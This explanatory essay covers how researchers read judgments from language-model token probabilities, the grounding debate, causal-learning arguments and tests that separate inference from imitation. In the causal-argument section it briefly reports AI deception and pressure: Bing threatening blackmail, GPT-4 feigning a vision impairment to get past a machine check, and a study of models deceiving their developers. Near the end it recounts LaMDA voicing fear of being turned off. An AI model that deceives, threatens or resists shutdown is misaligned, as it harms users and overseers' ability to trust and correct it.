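# Can language models reproduce human-like reasoning from token probabilities without functional grounding?

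## How is a judgment read from a language model's token probabilities?

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of human writing, then train some of them further to build chatbots such as ChatGPT. The probabilities often match human judgments, including judgments about what a character in a story believes and what would have happened if events had gone differently. Researchers disagree about whether the match comes from anything like reasoning, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what they measure.

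In a short story, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is out, Mary moves the book to a basket. John comes back, and the text stops at "John thinks the book is in the". Most people would continue with "box", because John did not see Mary move the book. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. It tests whether someone can report a character's mistaken belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 to study the age at which children begin to understand other people's beliefs.

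A language model's response to the same story is a long list of possible continuations, each with a probability. Part of such a list might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Probability | Log probability (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| same | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| box | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| basket | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| everything else together | 0.82 | |

The most likely word here is not an answer, because the sentence could continue with "the same place". Researchers therefore compare only the probabilities of the two words they care about. Dividing the probability of "box" (0.06) by that of "basket" (0.02) gives 3, and the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, is the log odds of "box" against "basket". The log odds are positive when "box" is more probable, negative when "basket" is, and zero when the two are equally probable. Subtracting the log probability of "basket" from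 that of "box" gives the same result.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) took this measurement from 41 models on 192 short passages. They put human answers on the same scale by counting them. If 75 of 100 participants finish the sentence with "box" and 25 with "basket", the human log odds are also ln 3.

A single value is hard to interpret, because a model might favour "box" only because the word is more common or comes earlier in the story. So Trott and colleagues also used versions in which the first character is present for the move, which makes "basket" the right answer. If the log odds drop from 1.1 to 0.4 between the two versions, the probabilities respond to John's absence, but 0.4 still favours "box", so the model gets the second version wrong. A model can therefore be sensitive to John's absence without being accurate, and a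 study may report either measure.

### Where the numbers come from

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts that list, layer by layer, based on the tokens before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, and no longer reflect the animal if "baseball" came earlier.

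At the end the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If *z* stands for a score, the probability of "box" is

P(box) = exp(*z*<sub>box</sub>) / Σ exp(*z*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The same sum stands under every probability, so it cancels when one divides P(box) by P(basket), and the log odds come out as *z*<sub>box</sub> − *z*<sub>basket</sub>. That is why a strong showing for "same" does no harm to the comparison. Training consists in adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that govern all these steps, so that the token which actually came next in a human text gets a higher probability. The training objective makes no reference to beliefs or to events, only to tokens.

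A long word may be split into several tokens, whose probabilities must be multiplied together. Suppose the book was in a cupboard, and the tokenizer splits the word into "cup" and "board". If "cup" has probability 0.03 and "board" has probability 0.9 after "cup", the whole word has probability 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027. Trott and colleagues do the equivalent calculation by adding log probabilities. The same method works for whole sentences, but each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so long sentences tend to score low regardless of their quality. The usual solution is to compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one targeted respect and are otherwise as alike as possible.

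A harder problem is that one answer can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" can be equally good answers to a question but must split the probability between them. If only "computer" is a permitted answer, the probability given to "PC" isn't counted. In John's story, suppose the model gives 0.06 to "box", 0.02 to "basket" and 0.05 to "hamper". The log odds of "box" against "basket" are then 1.1 in favour of "box", even though the two words for the basket total 0.07. Holtzman and colleagues proposed correcting each option for how likely it is in that kind of task without the particular question, which helps with words that are rare everywhere.

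*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing wordings cannot change which answer wins if all the text outside the permitted answers has less total probability than the gap between the top two. The invented example does not meet this condition, because the gap is 0.04 and the outside text holds 0.92. This does not make the answer wrong, since most of that 0.92 probably has nothing to do with boxes or baskets, but someone has to examine the outside text to find out.

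Many human judgments are ratings rather than choices between two words. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, asked three OpenAI models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much blame or credit a contestant in a team game deserved. They took the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each number. If "5" has 40% and "10" has 60%, the rating is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. This takes one query, whereas the alternative is to ask the same question many times and average the replies. However, the average loses some information. A model that splits its probability between 5 and 10 in this way gets the same score as a model that answers 8 every time, although the difference matters for a theory of how the judgment comes about.

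### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The meaning of a token probability depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities are the most direct record of patterns in that text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on examples of requests and suitable responses, often with human ratings of its output. Its probabilities therefore reflect what a helpful assistant would write as well as what people in general write. Such a model may also begin with a pleasantry or restate the question, so that its first token is not an answer. Researchers commonly avoid this problem by supplying an opening such as "My answer is" and reading the probabilities after it.

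With a reasoning model, which has learned to write out a train of thought before it answers, the method more or less breaks down. One could read the probability of "box" before the reasoning starts, but the model does not normally answer at that point. One could read it afterwards. By then the text is likely to contain a sentence to the effect that John still believes the book is in the box, and "box" has a probability close to 1 because it repeats a conclusion already on the page. The quantity one wants is an average over every train of thought *r* that the model might have written:

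P(box | story) = Σ P(*r* | story) × P(box | story, *r*).

Nobody can compute that sum because there are too many possible texts, but we can estimate the odds by running the model repeatedly and counting its answers. If 75 runs in 100 end in "box" and the rest in "basket", the estimated log odds are again 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.23. This is a good measurement of the model's answers, but it loses the fine detail that made token probabilities attractive.

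### Measuring a judgment and asking for one

Researchers can also ask the model for a judgment, as they would ask a person. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this approach with measuring probabilities directly. To measure a model's grasp of subject-verb agreement, for example, they would give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". To prompt for the same judgment, they would quote the fragment and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give identical probabilities both ways. The two methods gave different probabilities in the six models they tested, all small or old by present standards (three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5). Measurement gave better or similar accuracy in nearly every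 case, and the less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the measured values.

They concluded that a model that fails to answer a question correctly may still have the relevant knowledge. They likened the measured probabilities to competence, the linguist's term for what a speaker knows, and the prompted answers to performance, what the speaker manages to do on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a model's errors can't be excused this way, because a person who slips can recover with more time, whereas a model's output follows directly from what it has learned. On this view, the model's errors are errors of competence. Katzir's argument looks weaker now that models can take more time by writing out their reasoning before they answer.

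The advantage of measurement has not held up in larger models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Measuring was more accurate than asking in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in models of that size or more. The two methods agreed only weakly on individual items, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for chance because two unrelated methods that each got 90% of the pairs right would already agree on 82% of them. Song and colleagues also found no sign that a model's prompted answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point.

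Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, offers an explanation of why asking a model which sentence is better can work better than measuring each sentence's probability. The study tested whether 17 instruction-tuned models put emphasis in the right place. For example, if asked whom Phil gave a book to, one may reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" but hardly "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Measured probabilities beat chance in every model. Asking worked poorly in the small models but reached 95.3% in the largest Gemma 4 model, the best result for any model and method. Pasternak scored the answers by the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B", combining results from both sentence orders, so asking also relies on token probabilities. Pasternak suggests that models seldom produce capitals or boldface unprompted, which makes the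 probabilities of both sentences low and the comparison noisy, whereas a model choosing between two sentences only has to read them. This explanation predicts that stranger markings should hurt measurement more, and when random strings of symbols replaced the capitals, the number of cases in which asking significantly outperformed measuring rose from five to twelve.

It seems best to treat token probabilities and answers to direct questions as different measures, perhaps related more like production and comprehension than like an accurate measure and a distorted one. The gap between them may be small in some domains. When Trott and colleagues rephrased their false-belief passages as questions for 21 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

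Researchers often have to rely on a model's written answers because companies withhold the probabilities. Hu and Levy reported that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary log probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before their paper's acceptance. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to drop any request for log probabilities while reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language guide to calling its Claude models through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform, but J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, reported that newer models no longer returned them. Evidence from token probabilities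 therefore comes mostly from open models and older commercial ones, and findings about the strongest systems rest largely on what those systems write.

### Two explanations of the same number

The judgments that matter most below involve theory of mind and counterfactuals. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. Its best-known test is the false-belief task. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If John had stayed in the room, he would have looked in the basket". One can read a model's judgment of this counterfactual the same way as before, by stopping the sentence after "in the" and comparing the probabilities of "basket" and "box".

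Suppose a model passes, with log odds of 1.1 for "box" in the original story and the reverse when John stays. It may have made an inference about the situation, in which case something inside the model represents that John was away when the book moved, and the prediction depends on that. It may also have used learned patterns of wording, because stories in which somebody leaves and an object moves are common in human writing and tend to end in a certain way. The verb could help too. Trott and colleagues note that "X thinks P" plausibly appears in many places where P is uncertain or false. Critics who favour the second explanation point to the simplicity of the training objective. Keller and Eisenmann answer that this criticism misunderstands optimisation, and that a simple objective does not rule out cognition in the system it produces. The log odds of this one story cannot settle the matter,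 because both explanations predict the same value.

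## Could a system trained on text be functionally grounded?

A language model trained on text has had no contact with boxes, baskets or people. On one view, its words therefore cannot be about such things, and it cannot be working out what John believes about a box. If so, we could decide between the two explanations without any experiment. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its standard form in 1990, when he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up the word for "horse" would lead to more characters, never to a horse. Philosophers call the missing connection between words and things grounding, and they disagree about whether training on text can supply it.

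### Several things called grounding

Functional grounding means that a system uses its words or internal states to track, predict and act on what they are about, beyond their statistical ties to other words. In the story of John and the book, this would require an internal state that tracks where John last saw the book, changes when the story changes that fact, and affects which word comes next. Referential grounding is a connection between internal states and things in the world that makes the states be about those things. Either kind of grounding can exist without the other. Someone who overhears the word "quark" and repeats it to a friend has probably referred to quarks, although she can't use the word to track, predict or act on them. A program that plays chess against itself tracks the pieces very well, although there may be no board anywhere for its states to refer to.

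In 2023, Thomas Carta and colleagues used the term "functional grounding" for models that act. They put a small language model, Flan-T5, in a simulated world described in text and let it choose actions such as turning or picking up a key. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it reached its goals. In their sense, the word "key" is grounded to the extent that the model can use it to predict and control what happens.

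In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) uses the same name for something weaker, the roles that words or pieces play relative to one another in a system. A bishop in chess has no meaning beyond its role, which is to move and capture along diagonals. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, therefore captures all of a bishop's meaning. Words have such roles too. For example, anyone who accepts that ants are insects must accept that ants are animals. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) calls roughly the same thing inferential semantics. That name is less confusing, because a system could have inferential semantics without tracking anything in the world.

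Lyre adds two dimensions of grounding. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's use of language, and Lyre thinks the strongest models have about as much of it as a young child. Causal grounding comes from contact with things, and Lyre thinks models have it indirectly. People who have seen fires write about them, and a model trained on their writing develops internal states whose structure resembles the world's. In 2021, for example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reconstructed the structure of human colour perception from models that had never processed an image.

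Lyre regards all three kinds of grounding as matters of degree. He illustrates this for causal grounding with Papageno, an imaginary person who grows up in a bare room with unlimited books, radio and telephone but no pictures. Lyre then gives him images and video, later direct sight, and finally a body that can act. Each step connects Papageno more closely to the world, but no single step seems to be the point at which his words begin to mean something. Lyre concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. However, the comparison makes them seem slightly more grounded than they are, because a human Papageno would presumably feel hunger and the floor beneath him even in the bare room.

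### The octopus argument

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and most of those intentions concern things outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land. But it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A.

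The octopus then cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place. Its small talk is convincing because it resembles what B used to send. One day a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to fend it off. The octopus doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that it never knew what any of the words meant, and that its earlier messages seemed meaningful only because A supplied the meaning. A language model learns from the same kind of evidence, so on their view it doesn't learn meaning either.

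The bear episode is a prediction about behaviour, and for language models it has turned out wrong, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. One could reply that the octopus had only two people's correspondence to learn from, whereas the models' training data contain many accounts of bear attacks. That would make the octopus's problem a lack of text, but Bender and Koller meant to show that no amount of text would be enough. As Lyre summarises the argument, the octopus would fail to grasp meaning however accurate its predictions became. On that reading, no behaviour counts for or against the conclusion, which depends entirely on how meaning is defined. Lyre answers that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. Philosophers and psychologists attribute meaningful mental states to people to explain their behaviour, so anyone who denies such states to a system that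 behaves the same way needs another explanation of its behaviour.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate Harnad's question for systems that compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, and argue that training on text can be enough. They first separate referential grounding from four other things that go by the name of grounding. These are links from a word to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, and to a stored body of facts. All four connect one representation to another. A mental image of a dog has to be about dogs before it can lend its meaning to the word "dog", so something else must explain how the image got its meaning. (They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.)

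The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The internal states stand in the right causal and informational relation to the world.
2. A history of selection has given those states the function of carrying that information.

Both conditions come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning through function. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire and meets the first condition. But every effect carries information about its cause, and smoke cannot misrepresent anything. The second condition makes misrepresentation possible. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform it. Likewise, evolution favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. When an illusion activates those cells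 where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

Language models meet the first condition only through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this disqualifies the models, because people depend on one another in the same way. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but our statements about it still refer to it because a chain of testimony connects us to people who have. A language model is another link in that chain. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen likewise argue that a model's words refer because they have a history of referential use. The second condition requires more than this history. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that appeals to history can make reference seem to require too little, as though an output only had to be traceable through the training data to some person's use of the word.

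That condition is harder to meet, since the training objective is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument that models can meet it is based on later training on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training selects internal states for carrying information about the world. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that models were already impressive before this stage, and that such a marginal procedure could hardly make the difference between having and lacking meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the quality of a system's output is a separate question from whether that output means anything.

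More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself. Many different texts describe the same situation, so a model can often predict more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the texts. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues found patterns in the model's internal activity that showed whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they altered the activity so that an opponent's square counted as the current player's, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

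Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that Othello has fixed rules and a fixed set of things to track, whereas ordinary text has neither. Still, the experiment is good evidence of functional grounding in one small domain, even if one rejects their theory of meaning. It identifies a state in the model that tracks the board position and shows that the model's predictions depend on that state. A comparable result for John's story would be a state that tracks what John has seen.

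Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is rewarded in training for the matching, which doesn't clearly give its internal states the function of tracking anything further. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The language model never learns from the robot's successes or failures, so the body adds nothing to its grounding. In a later post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they contrast these systems with newer ones like Google's Gemini Robotics, where training ties perception to action and to whether the action succeeded.

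On this account, having grounded states is not the same as having understanding, knowledge or agency. For example, cells can represent edges without knowing anything about them. A commenter on the post worried that this makes grounding very easy to achieve, since even a simple automatic controller has internal states that engineers chose to guide successful behaviour. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding, and whether models could be just as successful without it.

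One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiments suggests that a system trained on text could be functionally grounded. In it, an untrained model's random starting parameters happen to equal those of a fully trained one. The untrained model has no history of selection, so on their account its states are about nothing. Yet it would give "box" and "basket" the same probabilities as the trained model, by the same internal steps. Referential grounding in their sense therefore makes no difference to what the model computes, so it cannot be what separates inference from learned wording in John's story. Functional grounding depends on what the states do, which would be the same in both models.

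### Does the model borrow its grounding?

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student at the University of Bucharest, accepts that training involves real selection but denies that it selects for the right thing. Cojocariu compares a language model with a frog. Frogs whose visual cells responded to flies ate and the others went hungry, so frogs were selected through their own contact with the world. Training selects a language model for producing adequate language. People who rate its answers do check them against the world, but the model receives only a number attached to a piece of text, so Cojocariu says that it borrows its connection to the world from the raters.

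He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, because they stop responding when it goes away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's parameters, but no fire has to be present when the model processes the word "fire." He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside is now lethal, but the model keeps generating suggestions to step outside for fresh air until its developers retrain it on text from Mars.

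I think the objection about raters is the stronger of the two, and it is partly empirical. If raters share a false belief, training on their preferences selects for asserting it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this problem by assuming that the judges reward only truth. Cojocariu's account of what the training selects for is more accurate when approval and truth diverge, though the two accounts hardly differ when raters check their facts carefully. His objection does not apply to training where nobody judges the wording, as when a robot's training preserves certain states because they helped it pick up a cup. Cojocariu would still deny that the robot is grounded, because he thinks grounding requires an organism that meets things one at a time, from its own position, with something at stake.

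The Mars example is less persuasive. A model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, so one sentence about where the settlers live can change them without retraining, and researchers can measure whether the change is large enough. Still, a model trained only on text differs from a settler who knows dust storms only by report, because some of the settler's other words rest on direct experience and none of the model's do. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their post that this complete dependence on other people sets language models apart from animals.

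Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficient mastery of language. If he is right, a model's answers about John are not evidence that it is grounded in Cojocariu's sense, but a lack of such grounding is also no reason to expect the answers to be wrong.

### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard sorts the literature into five positions on what language models have:

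1. They have syntax and no semantics. Bender and Koller are his leading recent example.
2. They have inferential semantics but no reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this in 2022.
3. They also have reference, because their internal structure resembles the structure of the world. Søgaard places Lyre here, along with his own earlier work.
4. They also have reference, but because they are linked to human speakers through chains of communication. Mandelkern and Linzen hold this view.
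5. They have inferential semantics, and only chatbots trained on human feedback acquire reference. Søgaard places Coelho Mollo and Millière here.

The last label does not fit Coelho Mollo and Millière perfectly, since they allow that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Cojocariu, whom Søgaard does not discuss, would belong in the second group, because he grants that models have an excellent command of how words relate to each other.

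Søgaard thinks the first two positions hardly differ. Models handle synonyms, analogies and entailments they have not seen before, and they are too small to have memorised all their training data, so it would be odd to deny them inferential semantics. He uses translation to support the third position over the second. Models trained on different languages arrange their words in such similar patterns that researchers can align them and extract a bilingual dictionary without translated text. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to each other. I am not sure this follows, since two languages could have similar internal patterns simply because their speakers live in similar ways. Søgaard himself calls the result weak reference, meaning reference to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière would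 say that this still leaves one representation tied to another.

He objects that the fifth position implies that identical models can differ in whether they have reference. Suppose a model is already so good that training on human feedback leaves all its parameters unchanged. The resulting chatbot would have reference and the original would not, even though they are identical. If people copied both files thousands of times, only the copies of the chatbot would have reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that training which changes nothing has selected nothing, so the two models do not differ in this case. When training does change the parameters, they accept that a model which reached the same parameters by luck would lack whatever grounding the training had provided.

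Søgaard thinks the fourth position has the opposite fault and is too permissive. If a causal link to human text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would qualify. He ends up with a sixth position that combines the third and fourth. On this view, colour words might get their reference through internal structure, and proper names through chains of communication.

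### Can a text predictor learn about causes?

One could grant that a model's words refer and still doubt that it can reason about minds. The philosopher Justin Tiehen argues this way in a 2026 paper. His objection is about causes. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal description:

- **Association** covers which things go together, as in P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* when one observes *x*.
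- **Intervention** covers what happens when somebody changes something, as in P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* when one sets *x* from outside.
- **Counterfactual** statements cover what would have happened in a particular case if *x* had been different, given what did happen.

Tiehen's example comes from church records in the Spanish city of Murcia. From 1600 to 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Long dry spells in that region tend to come before rain and also lead people to pray, so the economists who studied the records do not think that prayer brought the rain.

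Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose half of all days follow a dry spell. The church has prayed before 80% of those days and 20% of the others, and it rains on 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Then 80% of the days after prayer, and 20% of the days without it, also follow a dry spell, so

P(rain | prayer) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26,

P(rain | no prayer) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14.

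If someone instead made the church pray whatever the weather, half the days would still follow a dry spell, and

P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

Forbidding prayer would give 0.20 as well, because prayer does nothing. If prayer did bring rain, the same records of prayer and rain could fit P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.26. Adding the dry spells to the records would not show whether prayer affects rain, because all the figures also fit a world in which prayer causes dry spells and dry spells cause rain. Ruling out that world requires more information, such as an experiment or the knowledge that the dry spell came first. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues have proved a general version of this result. Pearl concludes that no system, human or machine, can learn causes from associations unless it begins with some causal assumptions.

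From here Tiehen's argument goes as follows:

1. A system cannot learn about causes from associations alone, unless it starts with causal assumptions.
2. Standard language models learn from associations alone and start with no causal assumptions.
3. So they do not understand causes.
4. Theory of mind is a causal theory.
5. So language models do not have a theory of mind.

The fourth premise reflects the view that people understand each other through an informal theory with clauses such as "belief and desire combine to cause action". Tiehen regards this view as dominant in psychology. For example, John's belief that the book is in the box and his desire for it cause him to look there. Tiehen illustrates with a miniature theory in which injury causes pain, pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn what they are from their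 places in this sequence, but only if she already knew what "causes" means. He adds that a system with no concept of belief cannot intend to change anyone's beliefs. He infers that a language model can produce the sentence "It is raining", with its ordinary meaning, but cannot assert that it is raining.

Tiehen accepts that models do well on false-belief tasks and attributes this to how text presents mental states. Mental states are invisible, so a child who sees Joanna crying has to infer that she is in pain. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to observe as "crying". A model can therefore learn how mental words go together with other words without needing to infer a hidden cause. This is the learned-wording explanation of John's log odds, and it adds a reason why a text predictor would not need the process that the other explanation proposes.

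### Replies to the causal argument

One reply is that text contains more than associations. Bareinboim's proof is about inferring the causal relation between prayer and rain from statistics on prayer and rain. A language model learns from statistics on words, and people use words to state causes and report experiments. If a bishop of Murcia had ordered prayers on days drawn by lot, and a chronicler had written that it rained no more often on those days, readers would know the result of an intervention they had not made. People have already written the causal assumptions that Pearl asks for into the training text.

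A model might only repeat such reports, which is why Matej Zečević and colleagues have called language models "causal parrots". Testing this requires questions about causal systems that no text describes. Tiehen could also object that a model cannot learn from a sentence about causes unless it already understands the word "cause", which is again a question of grounding. Those who think a word's meaning is its role in inference will say that a model understands "cause" if it draws the right conclusions from it in unfamiliar cases.

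A second reply is that a learner can pick up a method for finding causes just by watching. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained artificial agents to imitate recordings of an expert who experimented on a set of variables and then used the results. The agents did not act during training. Once they could act, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. A language model could also apply such strategies after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. This does not contradict the proof, because the agents did eventually intervene. It means that a system trained on passive data can still discover causes later if it can act or ask for an experiment. That ability is less useful to a model that only has to finish a sentence about John.

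The third reply is that the second premise is out of date for the systems most people use. Developers train chatbots and reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or an action and the outcome determines how its parameters change. Its choice depends only on the input text and a random draw, so no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the result. The training therefore provides information about the effects of the model's own actions, which belongs to Pearl's second level. When the outcome is a person's approval, those effects are partly psychological. This training makes causal learning possible but does not guarantee it, because a model can acquire a habit that earns reward without representing why it works.

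The first premise is a mathematical result when the data are observations of the variables themselves. Whether a model can extract causal knowledge from what people write is an empirical question, and so is the second premise. The fourth is a theory about human psychology with a serious rival, simulation theory, according to which people understand others by using their own minds as a model. Tiehen sets this rival aside, but if it is right, a system could attribute beliefs the way people do without a causal theory of minds.

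Tiehen also predicts that a system with a theory of mind would use it constantly, because it could get what it wants by informing, pleading, threatening or lying. He finds little sign of this. His main examples date from 2023. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail the philosopher Seth Lazar but didn't follow through. In the other, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a test designed to keep out machines, though Tiehen questions how much of this the model did on its own initiative. He grants that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence for theory of mind than any score on a false-belief task, and that a 2024 study of models that appeared to deceive their developers during training may be relevant.

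## What kind of test could tell inference from imitation?

Tiehen's preference for lying over test scores as evidence reflects a general problem, which is that a right answer shows little about how a system reached it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the disagreement about models to this problem. Some researchers look for a behaviour match, meaning that a model gives the same answers as people. Others look for a computation match, meaning that it reaches those answers by the same kind of process. Most studies that credit models with theory of mind report a behaviour match, while most that deny it look for signs that the computation differs, so both can be right about the same model.

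Hu and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication. A stored table of answers can pass a test of whether a model gives the same products as people, but it fails a test of whether the model has learned the procedure people use, except perhaps for the small products that people also know by heart. Computation match is harder to test in theory of mind because psychologists disagree about the human procedure. The candidates include the causal theory that Tiehen assumes, the rival simulation theory, and a proposal that people go straight from visible cues to a judgment.

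Their other example is the mirror test. Researchers put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show it a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes, but that doesn't show that it recognises itself. The test still works for children because nobody has built them to pass it.

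### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. Block imagined a machine that stores every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

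Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, though that process need not be human. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but had quite different psychological mechanisms.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Block supposes, somewhat arbitrarily, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) estimates that the judge could type about 10<sup>367</sup> different things in a single turn, even with a vocabulary restricted mostly to 10,000 common words. The observable universe has room for only about 10<sup>185</sup>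 of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful.

Block answers that the table only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. He adds that anyone who amends the definition to exclude impossibly large tables concedes that the process matters. This seems right as philosophy, but the size of the table still matters for real machines. McDermott considers a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat it. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name. A program can avoid this by storing the name, but then it is keeping track of something the judge said. Adding enough such shortcuts would amount to ordinary research in artificial intelligence, and it would no longer be obvious that the resulting program lacked intelligence.

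Language models are not literal lookup tables either. They are too small to hold all their training data, as Søgaard noted, and they produce text that those data do not contain, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, so they do well on problems similar enough to their training examples and fail on others. This version of the imitation hypothesis is the one worth testing, and the argument from size does not rule it out. Nor does that argument show that a short test requires more than lookup, since a table with only 192 rows, one for each passage, would pass Trott and colleagues' false-belief test.

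### The gaming problem

Nobody is likely to build Block's machine, but developers routinely train systems to write as people do. In an essay carried by YFile (2023), York University's news site, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described how this affects tests for sentience, the capacity to feel. Scientists look for sentience in animals through behavioural markers, such as tending a wound. In 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was afraid of being turned off, and Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient. Those words would be evidence of fear if a person said them. But LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many descriptions of feelings that other people found believable, so it might well produce such words whether or not it felt anything.

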